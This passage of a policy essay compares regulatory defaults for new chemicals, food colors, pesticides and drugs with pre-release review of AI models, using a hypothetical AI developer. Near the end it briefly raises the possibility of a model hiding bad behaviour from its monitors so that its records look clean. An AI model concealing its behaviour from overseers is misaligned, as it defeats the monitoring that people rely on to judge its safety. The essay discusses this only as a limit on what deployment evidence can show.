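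The first route was close to circular, since EPA needed evidence that a chemical might be harmful before it could order tests to find out whether it was. The second route avoided this problem for widely used chemicals, but EPA still had to gather evidence on production and exposure and defend a formal rule for each set of tests. GAO found that the law generally put the cost of obtaining data on the agency. A company that had never tested its chemical had no results to hand over and could expect EPA to have trouble requiring tests.

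By 2005, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. Many of the 62,000 were probably rare or harmless, but companies made or imported about 2,800 chemicals in amounts of at least a million pounds a year, and 200 is only about 7% of that number.

In 1998, EPA launched the voluntary High Production Volume Challenge Program with industry and environmental groups. Companies agreed to supply data on the basic properties of those roughly 2,800 chemicals. By 2005 they had begun to do so, which was far more than EPA had achieved by ordering tests. But the industry had not agreed to test 300 of the chemicals EPA originally identified, and the program did not cover chemicals made in smaller quantities, some of which EPA thought might need testing too.

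GAO also doubted that data from the voluntary program would be enough to determine the risks, and nobody was required to decide what the data showed. Even with enough data, EPA could not restrict a chemical until it had shown an unreasonable risk with evidence that would stand up in court, and its officials told GAO that this standard was hard to meet. A court had already overturned the agency's ban on asbestos, a known cause of cancer.

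### What Congress changed in 2016

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act became law in June 2016 with support from both parties. Under the current text of the U.S. Code, a company may not start making a new chemical until EPA has reviewed it and made one of three determinations:

- **The chemical presents an unreasonable risk.** EPA must restrict or prohibit it.
- **EPA has too little information, or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or production and exposure will be substantial.** EPA must issue an order, and the company may make the chemical only on the order's terms.
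- **The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk.** The company may start immediately.

The second determination lets EPA formally state that it does not know whether a chemical is safe. The company can often proceed under restrictions while it develops the missing information. This resembles precautionary treatment of an AI model, except that the regulator chooses the safeguards. Since 2016, the company can also no longer suspend an order by objecting to it.

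If EPA misses its deadline, the company still has to wait for a decision, which EPA remains obliged to make. EPA must also refund the company's fee, unless the company withheld required information or unduly delayed the review. Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) puts the fee for a new chemical at $37,000, with an 80% discount for small businesses. The refund does little for a manufacturer with an idle plant, and it takes money from an agency that is already behind.

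Congress may not have realized how much it was changing. Freedhoff and Dimitrios Karakitsos, who negotiated the law as Senate staffers, both recall EPA advising that the new provisions would only write the agency's existing practice into law. Some of EPA's career staff had been told the same and later said the final text shocked them. Congress required a full review of every new chemical but kept the 90-day limit, which EPA had previously met partly by letting chemicals through without a full review.

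### The backlog

The most detailed recent count comes from the American Chemistry Council, the chemical manufacturers' trade association, which is campaigning for faster reviews. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reports that EPA had 453 new chemicals under review on May 28, 2026. Of these, 416 were past the 90-day limit, and 307 had been waiting for more than a year. Elsewhere, the same page gives 409 late reviews out of 446, but the share is about 92% either way.

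That share exaggerates how often EPA is late, because a review that takes five years stays in the count for five years, while one finished in two months soon drops out. The law also allows extensions of up to 90 days, so some of the 416 may not have been legally late. The 307 that had waited more than a year were late even allowing for an extension.

In its *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), the law firm Beveridge & Diamond reports a larger backlog of 571 submissions on June 1, down from 584 in January. This count probably includes other types of application, such as exemptions for chemicals made in small quantities. Freedhoff, who has no obvious reason to exaggerate the delays, agrees that four administrations have struggled with a backlog and the 90-day deadline.

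Companies also submit far fewer new chemicals for review than before. Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026), in *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA*, report testimony from John Carey of dsm-firmenich, a fragrance ingredient maker. Carey said that EPA received 593 notices in 2015 and 154 in 2025, a fall of about 74%, and argued that innovation had moved abroad. His company had nine notices pending from 2020 and 2021. At the same hearing, the American Chemistry Council said that 70% of its members had introduced new chemicals outside the United States because of the delays.

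Higher fees may explain part of the decline. EPA acknowledges that companies generally submit fewer notices when fees rise, and it more than doubled the standard fee in 2024. But the steepest drop came in the 2017 fiscal year, before EPA set its first fees under the new law, so the reform itself, or uncertainty about it, more likely caused most of the decline. The decline is also not entirely a loss, because some of the missing chemicals may have been ones that EPA would once have let through without knowing whether they were safe.

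Slow full reviews also make exemptions more attractive. A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can usually apply for a low-volume exemption, which EPA is supposed to review in 30 days. These and related exemptions now account for more than half of all annual applications. Tracey Woodruff, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, told the House that since the reform EPA had granted low-volume exemptions to more than 600 PFAS, a group of chemicals known for persisting in the environment. For years, companies could use the exemption to bring PFAS to market without a full review, but PFAS no longer qualify.

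### Too few staff or too strict a standard?

Freedhoff blames the backlog mainly on a lack of resources. Early in the Biden administration, she told Congress that the new chemicals program had about half of what it needed, and she thinks this is still largely true. By March 2026, the part of EPA that administers the act, including the new chemicals program, had lost about 40 of its roughly 360 staff in little more than a year. The agency's legal team for chemicals and pesticides had lost about a third of its attorneys.

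Another explanation for the delays is that companies submit poor applications. According to the House committee's *Chemicals in Commerce* (2026), a witness from the Environmental Defense Fund blamed the companies at a 2025 hearing. If an application lacks important information, EPA has to wait for the company to supply it or base its decision on cautious assumptions.

Industry representatives deny that a lack of data caused the delays. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) reports that Richard Engler, who testified to the Senate for the Coalition for Chemical Innovation, instead blamed ambiguous wording in TSCA. EPA has to consider "reasonably foreseen" uses as well as those the company intends, and decide whether the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk. Engler argued that EPA therefore restricts the vast majority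 of new chemicals, including biodegradable ones safe enough for its own list of safer ingredients.

Accounts of the outcomes conflict. The American Chemistry Council's witness said that EPA had found an unreasonable risk in every new chemical it had reviewed since the reform, while Woodruff said that it had approved the overwhelming majority. Both descriptions can be roughly accurate if EPA usually finds a possible risk and then allows production under restrictions, because industry counts such a decision as a finding against the chemical and Woodruff counts it as an approval.

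A rough calculation suggests that the number of assessments is only part of the problem. If EPA formally assessed 20% of the 593 chemicals it received in 2015, it did about 120 assessments that year. In 2025 it had to assess all 154. That increase of about 30% seems too small to explain a backlog equal to almost three years of new submissions. The assessments have probably become more demanding, as industry argues. But EPA's staff have also had to evaluate existing chemicals under the 2016 law, and old cases take time they could spend on new ones.

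More money would probably help, though increases so far haven't solved the problem. EPA's allocation for its chemical risk program rose from an average of about $60 million a year between 2016 and 2022 to $96 million in 2025, but EPA estimated in 2024 that its main duties under the act cost $147 million a year. The Congressional Research Service cautions that extra funding may not speed up the more complex reviews.

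The two explanations are more compatible than they appeared in the hearings, because a standard that requires EPA to consider more possible uses also requires more staff. Congress could fund the thorough reviews it ordered or ask EPA to examine less, but only funding them would keep the protection it promised in 2016.

### Would the 2026 drafts restore permission by silence?

EPA's authority to charge fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026, which gave Congress an occasion to revisit the whole law. Republicans on the responsible House and Senate committees each released a discussion draft early that year.

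The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would still require a company to have a determination before starting production, rather than restoring the old rule that allowed production if EPA missed its deadline. EPA's head would have to explain a missed deadline in writing and could not delegate the task. This requirement might embarrass the agency into working faster, but it would not add toxicologists to do the reviews.

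The House draft would, however, weaken the default less obviously. EPA must now issue an order whenever it has too little information to evaluate a chemical. Under the draft, it would also need to find either that harm is more likely than not or that production and exposure will be substantial. Even then, EPA could choose not to issue an order, because the draft uses "may" where current law uses "shall". The draft also covers cases in which a company starts using a chemical after EPA has found the information insufficient but before EPA has written a rule restricting the chemical.

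So a company would still have to wait for EPA's answer, but if EPA answered that it didn't know, the company could apparently start production without restrictions. For a chemical made in small quantities, the old circularity would return in a stronger form, because EPA would have to show that harm was likely before it could restrict a chemical whose effects it could not evaluate.

The Senate draft is harder to interpret. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Summary of “The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act”* describes four tiers of review, so that EPA could spend less time on familiar types of chemical. Companies could get a faster review by paying EPA-accredited outside assessors to certify parts of an application in advance. The committee does not say in the summary what would happen if EPA ran out of time.

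Freedhoff told the committee that the draft left this unclear. The draft also barred EPA from asking for more time because of its own delays, even if it had lost staff for reasons outside its control. She warned that automatically ending unfinished reviews would bring back the system used before 2016. Senator Alex Padilla, a Democrat, raised the same concern. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell disagreed. It saw no way for a company to go to market after an unfinished review, except possibly through a new "stewardship pathway".

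On that pathway, a manufacturer would assess the chemical itself using EPA's methods and accept enforceable obligations along its supply chain. EPA would look only at the intended uses. Freedhoff thought the draft appeared to let such chemicals into commerce before EPA had fully reviewed even those uses. She did welcome keeping the chemical off EPA's general list, so that any other use would still need a review.

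| Rule | If EPA has not answered by the deadline | If EPA finds that it has too little information |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 law | The company may start production | EPA can restrict the chemical only with a second finding about possible risk or scale |
| 2016 law | The company must wait | EPA must issue an order, and the company must follow it |
| House draft | The company must wait, and the head of EPA must explain the delay | EPA may issue an order, but only with a second finding that harm is likely or the scale is substantial |
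| Senate draft | Disputed | EPA would need stronger evidence of risk, according to Freedhoff |

Neither draft is close to becoming law. By late March, neither had been introduced as a bill (Wiley Rein, *Proposed TSCA Amendments*, 2026). Congress then put off the changes as the midterm elections approached, and in September it extended EPA's fee authority only until December 11 (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). After Democrats won both chambers in November, Aidala judged that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make more substantive changes (*The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

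### The European rule: no data, no market

The European Union put the burden of producing evidence on companies. Under its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, a company that makes or imports at least one metric ton of a chemical a year must register it and submit safety data to be allowed to sell it. The EU applied the same rule to chemicals already on the market, with deadlines set mainly by quantity, the last in 2018. The regulator can therefore demand basic data without first showing that a chemical might be dangerous, which the 1976 law required EPA to do.

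But the EU registers chemicals without first deciding whether they are safe. It prohibits chemicals with missing data by default, but a company with a complete file can usually sell its product before the authorities have fully evaluated the data. Some hazardous chemicals need separate authorization. Under a similar rule for AI, Halden could not launch its model on March 1, because its outside tests would be unfinished. Once it filed the results, it could launch even if no one had decided whether three break-ins were too many.

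The House draft would also let EPA exempt a chemical from review if a regulator in another developed country had approved it for the same uses. EPA would presume the approval was sound unless there was evidence against it. This could avoid much duplicated work, but only where the other regulator has made a decision about the chemical's safety. A European registration alone would presumably not qualify.

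### Who pays for the delay

Before 2016, an unfinished review could hold up a manufacturer for about six months at most, unless EPA issued an order or went to court. Once that time ran out, the manufacturer could proceed, and workers and the public bore the risk that the chemical was harmful. Since 2016, the manufacturer has had to wait for the review to finish, sometimes for five years or more, so the burden of delay has shifted from the public to the manufacturer.

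The before-and-after comparison isn't a clean test, because Congress also gave EPA more work in 2016. The current law allows another comparison, with chemicals that were already in commerce. These still have default permission, since they can generally stay on sale while EPA evaluates them, and EPA misses its deadlines for them too. In March 2026, Freedhoff testified that EPA had not published even draft plans for five evaluations whose final plans had been due nine months earlier, and that it had not proposed or completed any new rules in the past year for chemicals it had finished evaluating.

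The default affects who complains. Manufacturers count every late review of a new chemical, and two congressional committees held hearings on their complaints within six weeks. Before 2016, a new chemical left EPA's list of pending cases when its review period ran out, whether or not anyone had judged it safe, so the visible backlog was much smaller. People exposed to such a chemical would rarely have known that EPA had not finished reviewing it.

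For existing chemicals, Congress gave manufacturers one reason to want EPA to finish its reviews. Federal decisions can override state restrictions, but Freedhoff testified that 35 of the 40 chemicals then under review had no protection from state restrictions because EPA had missed its deadlines. A company that sells nationwide may prefer one federal rule to many different state rules, even if it is in no hurry for EPA to find a risk.

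Delaying new chemicals can also harm the public, because a safer substitute can spend years awaiting review while the more harmful chemical it would replace stays on sale. The House draft would have EPA prioritize such substitutes, which seems sensible under any default. An AI law that held back only new models could create the same problem if a waiting model had better safeguards than the one people were already using.

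## Why were temporary permissions for food colors and pesticides extended for years?

Industrial chemicals already in commerce could stay on the US market indefinitely while EPA reviewed them. In 1960, Congress had been stricter with the dyes used in food, drugs and cosmetics. It provisionally permitted dyes already in use for two and a half years, and the permission would lapse unless industry had proved them safe by then. But Congress also let FDA postpone the deadline, and FDA kept doing so for decades. The European Union has similarly kept extending temporary permissions for pesticides.

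### The provisional color list

Before 1960, a company could sell a color unless FDA had tested it and found it unsafe. FDA was retesting old colors with newer methods, and most of those it reached were not harmless. It estimated that finishing could take "as much as 20 years". The Color Additive Amendments required industry to do the testing instead. About 84 colors went on the provisional list.

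The two and a half years ran out in January 1963 with the tests unfinished, so FDA extended the permissions. By February 1977, it had extended those for 23 colors another 12 to 16 times each, or roughly once a year.

At first, FDA said companies needed more time to finish their tests. In 1971, it asked for new tests on birth defects and reproduction. In 1976, it decided that the long-term toxicity studies of 31 colors, done in the 1960s, no longer met scientific standards, though none had shown harm. It told companies to repeat them and set January 31, 1981 as the new end date for the temporary permissions. This was supposed to "close the books", and FDA said it would consider further extensions only in "extraordinary circumstances".

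Companies missed that date for all 23 colors. FDA had raised the maximum dose for many of them partway through testing, so those tests had to start again. Laboratories were short of space and trained pathologists, and some ran out of the colors. FDA also admitted that its timetable had left no room for error. On March 27, 1981, it extended the permissions by one to three and a half years.

The FDA issued the extension almost two months after the old end date. In *McIlwain v. Hayes* (1981), opponents argued that the permissions had therefore expired and the FDA had nothing left to extend. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the FDA.

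### Two readings of "a reasonable period"

The opponents, including the consumer group Public Citizen, appealed. The D.C. Circuit upheld the extensions 2 to 1 in *McIlwain v. Hayes* (1982).

Robert Bork, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of the 1960 law. Congress had allowed FDA to postpone the end date "from time to time" for whatever "period or periods" it found necessary, and had set no limit on the number of extensions. FDA only had to judge that an extension was consistent with public health and that the tests were going forward in good faith and would finish as soon as reasonably practicable. Bork contrasted this with the 1962 drug law, which set a two-year grace period and gave FDA no power to extend it.

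The law described the provisional list as an interim measure "for a reasonable period", which Bork took to mean the time needed to finish the tests. He thought that many of the colors, perhaps all, would already have received permanent approval if testing methods had not changed since 1960. FDA said that no test results had yet suggested a problem with any of the 23 colors, and that it could end a permission at any time if a problem appeared.

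Judge Abner Mikva based his dissent on what Congress had intended. Industry had asked for a permanent exemption for existing colors, and Congress had refused. It had changed the law because it did not want the public exposed to untested dyes for 20 years while FDA worked through them, and 22 years had passed by the time he wrote. The health secretary had told Congress in 1960 that if a two-year feeding study did not settle whether a chemical was safe, the chemical should stay out of use until the question was settled. Mikva also pointed out that colors only make a product look better, so the public would lose little without them.

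Bork's reading of the statute was more persuasive, because Congress could easily have capped the extensions and did not. But his explanation for the delay could justify extensions indefinitely, because testing methods will presumably keep improving. An AI regulator that restarted its safety review whenever a better test appeared might never finish.

The claim that nothing was wrong with the colors was also becoming harder to defend. Mikva cited a preliminary National Cancer Institute report that Red No. 9 caused cancer. Bork answered that nobody appeared to have given the report to the FDA during the rulemaking, and that opponents could still petition the agency to act.

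### Red No. 3

The last of the new end dates was September 30, 1984, and FDA missed that one too. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that FDA extended the temporary permissions for ten colors, including Red No. 3, from December 1, 1984 to February 1, 1985. The Health Research Group petitioned FDA to ban all ten. FDA (1985) cited *McIlwain* when it extended temporary permissions again that September, and rejected a public interest group's objection that the extension put people at unnecessary risk.

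FDA permanently approved Red No. 3 for food and swallowed drugs in 1969, but its use in cosmetics and in drugs applied to the skin remained provisional. Studies then found thyroid tumors in male rats that ate large amounts of it. The Delaney Clause bars FDA from approving a color that causes cancer in people or animals. The agency had tried to make an exception for two other colors whose cancer risk it considered trivial, but a court rejected this in 1987, as the ELR's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) summary records.

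In 1990, FDA ended the provisional permissions for Red No. 3, which stopped companies from using it in lipstick. They could still use it in candy because withdrawing the permanent approval for food and swallowed drugs required a separate proceeding, which FDA said it intended to start. FDA revoked that approval only in January 2025, after health and consumer groups petitioned it in 2022. Food companies have until January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug companies until January 2028. FDA still says that the dye does not cause cancer in people the way it does in male rats, so the delay may have done little harm.

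A provisional permission can be safer than an early permanent approval. The provisional uses of Red No. 3 lasted almost 30 years under a law that initially allowed two and a half. The uses FDA had permanently approved, based on the weaker tests of the 1960s, remained legal for 35 years after the provisional uses ended. If FDA had ended the deferral early by permanently approving all 23 colors on the old evidence, it would have had more trouble removing any that later proved dangerous.

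### Boscalid's seven extensions

The EU first approves a pesticide's active ingredient for at most ten years. The manufacturer must apply for renewal at least three years before the approval expires, and the review is supposed to take no more than three years. One member country drafts an assessment, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reaches a conclusion, and the European Commission proposes a decision. Every step has a time limit except adopting the final decision.

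Article 17 of the pesticide regulation requires an extension if, "for reasons beyond the control of the applicant", the approval is likely to expire before a decision on renewal. The extension must be long enough to examine the application, and the manufacturer does not have to ask for it.

The EU approval of boscalid, a fungicide, was due to expire on July 31, 2018, and its manufacturer applied for renewal on time, in June 2015. The General Court of the European Union's *Pollinis France v Commission* (2025) covers the first six extensions, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/372* (2026) added a seventh. COLEAD's *EU Approval changes* (2026) gives the latest expiry date.

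| Date of extension | New expiry date | State of the review |
|---|---|---|
| June 27, 2018 | July 31, 2019 | Slovakia had not yet published its draft assessment |
| May 7, 2019 | July 31, 2020 | Draft published and public consultation finished |
| June 24, 2020 | July 31, 2021 | Manufacturer had answered EFSA on 122 points, but the review of hormonal effects was still to come |
| May 6, 2021 | July 31, 2022 | Assessment unfinished |
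| May 5, 2022 | July 31, 2023 | Assessment unfinished |
| May 4, 2023 | April 15, 2026 | EFSA needed more time for its conclusion |
| February 20, 2026 | March 31, 2028 | EFSA still needed more time for its conclusion |

The first five extensions were for only a year each, but all seven together add nine years and eight months to an approval that was meant to last ten years.

### What the General Court objected to

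Pollinis, a French environmental group, asked the Commission to review the fifth extension. The Commission refused, and Pollinis sued. On November 19, 2025, the General Court annulled the refusal.

The Commission had argued that nobody could add the extensions together, because the regulation contains no concept of an accumulated total and sets no limit on how often Article 17 applies. It also thought that several short extensions were better than one long one. The court disagreed on both points. If judges looked at each extension alone, they would treat the fifth like the first and never review the overall delay.

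The court described extensions as temporary and exceptional. The Commission must work out how much time each substance needs to complete the remaining steps and grant exactly that much. In 2022, it gave 50 substances a one-year extension each without explaining why a year was right for any of them. It must also keep the whole procedure within reasonable limits. In particular, extensions may not keep a substance on the market for a period that "greatly exceeds" that of its first approval.

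The Commission had blamed the delay on Slovakia, which was late with a revised report, and had not considered other causes. The court held that the Commission must check whether the manufacturer had contributed, since even a company that meets all its deadlines may cause a government to miss one, for example by supplying data with gaps that take a long time to fill.

The court made similar rulings the same day about glyphosate, a weedkiller, in *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025), and dimoxystrobin, another fungicide, in *PAN Europe v Commission* (2025). Dimoxystrobin shows the effect of delay most clearly. Agence Europe reported the campaign group PAN Europe as saying that the EU should have decided on it by 2016 and that the country reviewing it advised against renewal in 2017. The group sued over the seventh extension. PAN Europe's *Lessons from recent EU verdicts on pesticides* (2026)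 notes that the EU refused renewal in 2023, so farmers could use dimoxystrobin for about six years after the first official advice against it. The EU renewed glyphosate for ten years in 2023.

### Longer extensions and fewer reviews

Boscalid stayed on the market after the rulings. The court annulled only the Commission's refusal to review an extension that had expired in 2023. Three months later, the Commission extended boscalid again, along with 28 other substances.

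This time the European Commission matched the length of each extension to the work remaining. Four substances that needed only a committee opinion and a final decision got 12 months. Thirteen that were waiting for EFSA, including boscalid, got between 19.5 and 23.5 months. Twelve that the member countries had not finished assessing got 42 months. This follows the court's instructions and is more honest than pretending every review will finish within a year, but it gives the longest extensions to the substances whose reviews have made the least progress.

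The Commission used a single sentence for all 29 substances to say that it considered the reasons for the delays to be beyond the manufacturers' control. It gave slightly more explanation in July 2026, when it extended the approvals of 21 other substances after asking member countries and EFSA what had caused the delays. Three of these substances had already had nine extensions, according to the recitals reproduced in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1826* (2026), a page on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. Pyraclostrobin, a fungicide, had had ten, and its original approval had expired in 2014. Six weeks later, the EU renewed it for 15 years, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1976* (2026). By then, the extra time had exceeded the original approval period by more than two years, though it is arguable whether that counts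 as "greatly" exceeding it.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published less than a month after the rulings, would also lead to far fewer reviews, because most approvals would have no expiry date. The Commission said that national authorities lack the staff to meet most of their deadlines, and that routine renewals take up time they could spend on newer and probably safer substances. Substances with properties of particular concern would still need renewal. The Commission could choose others for reassessment, but foodwatch (2025), a campaign group that opposes the plan, notes that it would not have to choose any. Substances already under review, such as boscalid, would not get unlimited approval automatically.

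National governments want a smaller change. Under the position they agreed on September 30, 2026, first approvals would last 15 years and renewals 25, and only low-risk substances would get unlimited approval, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position. Today a first approval lasts up to ten years and a renewal up to 15, so a substance comes up for renewal in its 10th, 25th and 40th years. The governments' plan would drop one of those three reviews. That might help the authorities finish the others on time, but a danger that emerged early in a 25-year approval could go unexamined for much longer unless someone ordered a special review.

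### Chromium trioxide and the open-ended application

Another EU rule bans the most hazardous industrial chemicals from a set date, except for uses that the Commission has authorized. If a company applies for authorization at least 18 months before that date, it and its customers can continue without an extension until the Commission decides, however long that takes.

The ban on chromium trioxide, which companies use in chrome plating and which can cause lung cancer, was set for September 21, 2017. A group of suppliers had applied for authorization in 2015 on behalf of many customers. The Commission did not authorize their uses until December 2020, so the plating continued for more than three years after the ban date without a decision.

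The European Parliament challenged the authorization, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled most of it. The Commission had known the application lacked important information about workers' exposure, and had asked the companies to supply it later. The court held that the Commission could not authorize the uses before it had the information to assess their risks. But the court kept the authorization in force for up to a year so that plating would not have to stop while the Commission reconsidered.

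Critics can at least challenge the new regulation that an official has to sign for boscalid every year or two, but nobody had to sign anything while the chromium application was pending.

### Why the extensions add up

Suppose a regulator has given Halden, the hypothetical AI company, permission to sell its model until August 31, 2027, and the testers ask for three more months. Refusing would cut off every customer on a known date, while agreeing would add three months of a risk that has caused no visible harm so far. The regulator agrees. At the end of November, the testers ask again, and the choice looks the same except that more customers now depend on the model. The argument for extending has become stronger, although nobody has learned anything about whether the model is safe.

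Officials may also underestimate how long a temporary permission will last. If an unfinished review has a one-in-five chance of ending in any given year, it will take five years on average and has about an 11% chance of still being unfinished after ten. An official who grants a one-year permission has to defend only that year, even though the permission will last about five years on average.

The legal standards make repeated extensions easier because they mostly concern future progress. FDA had to find that testing would be completed as soon as practicable from then on, not that the previous 20 years had been reasonable. When the opponents in *McIlwain* complained that FDA had set an unrealistic date in 1977, Bork replied that it was unclear why that mistake should stop the agency from allowing more time now. This is fair to the companies, but it makes each missed deadline a reason for the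 next extension. AI companies can extend the deadlines in their own rules in the same way, as Anthropic did with its testing interval.

### The case for the companies

If a permission expired before a slow regulator finished its review, a company could lose the right to sell its product without having done anything wrong. Even as it ruled against the Commission, the General Court accepted that a substance approved under the rules should not suddenly become illegal because of delays its manufacturer could not control.

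Boscalid's manufacturer has a good claim to this protection. It applied on time, and when EFSA asked about 122 points in August 2019, it replied by the middle of September. More than six years later, EFSA had still not reached a conclusion. The color companies could make a similar claim, since they had run the tests FDA wanted and FDA then wanted different ones. A rule that punished companies for delays they didn't cause would also let officials ban a product by neglecting its file.

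The defense is weaker for a company that caused part of the delay, and regulators can't identify those companies if they never investigate the causes. The defense also addresses only fairness to the company. A farm worker who handles boscalid did not cause the delay either, but bears whatever risk the unfinished review might have found.

The General Court pointed out that the Commission can restrict how people use a substance while the review continues, so protecting the company from a sudden ban does not require leaving its permission unchanged. When the Commission explained its seven extensions for boscalid, it discussed how much more time the review needed, but not whether farmers should use less of the fungicide in the meantime.

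## Is it ever right to allow a product before the verdict?

When a review takes a long time, patients, farmers and other users lose as well as manufacturers, because they go without any benefit the product would have brought. Economists have tried to measure this loss to users since the United States tightened its drug law in 1962.

### The victims of waiting

Drug companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, according to the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributed that fall to changes in the market and estimated that, without the new law, the number would have recovered to about 41 a year. He was extrapolating from only 15 years of data, but a comparison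 with Britain also suggests that the law reduced the number of new drugs. The United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

Peltzman then weighed the useful drugs patients had lost against the money they no longer wasted on useless ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. He dealt with safety in a longer study, which Reason's *Trends* (1973) summarizes. He estimated that delaying a major drug, such as streptomycin for tuberculosis, would cost about $1 billion, while preventing a typical disaster like thalidomide would save about $100 million. He thought two more years of testing were at least as likely to delay such a drug as to prevent such a disaster. He admitted that the margins of error were large, and the result depends heavily on the dollar value one puts on an injured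 child.

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared Britain and the United States drug by drug, and found that from 1962 to 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States (*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, 1973). In *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag* (1974), he concluded that new drugs had harmed more people in Britain, but that they accounted for a very small part of all harm from drugs, and that Britain had gained on balance. Nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill, reached the United States five years after Britain. Econlib, an economics website, cites Wardell's estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from more dangerous sedatives in the meantime.

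Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, accepted that there was a lag but denied that it had hurt patients. According to Time's *The Drug Lag*, he said Americans had not missed out on any significant breakthroughs made in other countries.

Speed can matter even more in a pandemic. Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, concluded that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. He also pointed out that many people turn to unsafe or useless treatments that FDA does not control while they wait for a drug. Similarly, if a developer holds back an AI model, some customers may turn to an open model with no filters.

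This evidence supports reaching verdicts quickly more than it supports releasing products without them. Companies had tested the 2020 vaccines on tens of thousands of people before regulators authorized them. Wardell described Britain's permissive policy as "coupled with" more rigorous monitoring of drugs after release, so a country that copied only the permissive policy might not have done as well.

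### Evidence that comes only from use

Time's article also quotes the observation that widespread drug poisoning had only occurred after a drug went on the market. This is partly true by definition, since a drug can't poison many people until many people take it. But small trials do miss rare effects, and a developer's tests of an AI model can likewise miss rare behavior.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani model this problem mathematically in *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022). In their model, a company experiments before it introduces a product, people keep learning about the product afterwards, and it comes off the market once enough bad news accumulates. They conclude that regulators who require authorization should be lenient in granting it. Leniency makes sense if later withdrawal can correct some mistaken approvals.

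Withdrawing a product can be expensive, though. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) considered an activity whose side effects become clearer only once it is under way, when undoing it is costly. They identified when a regulator does better by committing in advance never to reopen its decision. In those cases, nothing people learn from the activity can change the decision, so learning is no longer a reason to allow it early.

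The argument also depends on someone looking for the evidence. A developer that lets a few hundred monitored customers use a model may learn more than one that sells it to millions and keeps poor records. And use can't settle every doubt, such as whether a model hides bad behavior from its monitors. One would expect months of clean records both from a safe model and from one that hides its bad behavior successfully.

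### Harm that nobody can undo

If a mistake would be permanent, it can be worth waiting even when going ahead looks slightly better on average. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes this argument about developing wilderness. Suppose a valley would probably be worth more as a reservoir, but scientists will know much more about its wildlife in five years. If the government preserves the valley, it can still build the dam later, but if it builds now and the wildlife turns out to be precious, the new knowledge comes too late. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, because it keeps both choices open until the evidence arrives.

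The OECD notes that this value exists only if there is uncertainty, something irreversible and an opportunity to learn. The argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) depends on the last condition. Amodei writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now because current models are a "gold mine of insight".

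AI releases vary greatly in how reversible they are. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. It can't recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. And if a customer has learned from a model how to produce a pathogen, the customer keeps that knowledge even if the company withdraws the model the same day.

The victims of a misused model usually had no say in its release. The developer collects revenue from a release while much of the harm falls on others, so it will tend to release models too readily. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* reaches a similar result for projects that affect the environment, where private decision-makers invest more than would be best for society.

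Once a product is on sale, its users and sellers also have a stake in keeping it there, as Makena's manufacturer did. A business that has rebuilt its customer service around an AI model would probably object to losing it over an unproven danger.

But precaution can count against either choice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because acting and not acting both create risks. If officials must avoid every choice that might cause serious harm, they can neither release a promising drug nor withhold it. People who think the principle favors one side have usually noticed only the risks on the other. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

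Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that slowing AI has its own dangers. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, thinks a wiser civilization would probably restrain AI considerably. But restraint could concentrate power, lose ground to authoritarian governments, or let progress build up and then reach an unprepared society all at once. He particularly emphasizes "building the brakes", which means developing the ability to slow down if the evidence gets worse. That is easier to defend than slowing down immediately, because it leaves open the choice of whether to slow down.

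### A break-even calculation

Sunstein's objection requires comparing the two risks, and a simple calculation helps. Suppose a review of an AI model will take T months and then settle whether the model is dangerous. The public gains b for each month the model is on sale. The probability that the model is dangerous is p, and a dangerous model would do harm H if people could use it during the review.

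Releasing the model immediately gains bT and brings an expected loss of p times H. Once the review is over, the result is the same either way, because a safe model will be on sale and a dangerous one will not. So release is better if

p < bT / H

If b is $10 million, T is three months and H is $2 billion, the limit is 30/2,000, or 1.5%. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous model in time to avert half the harm, the limit would be 3%.

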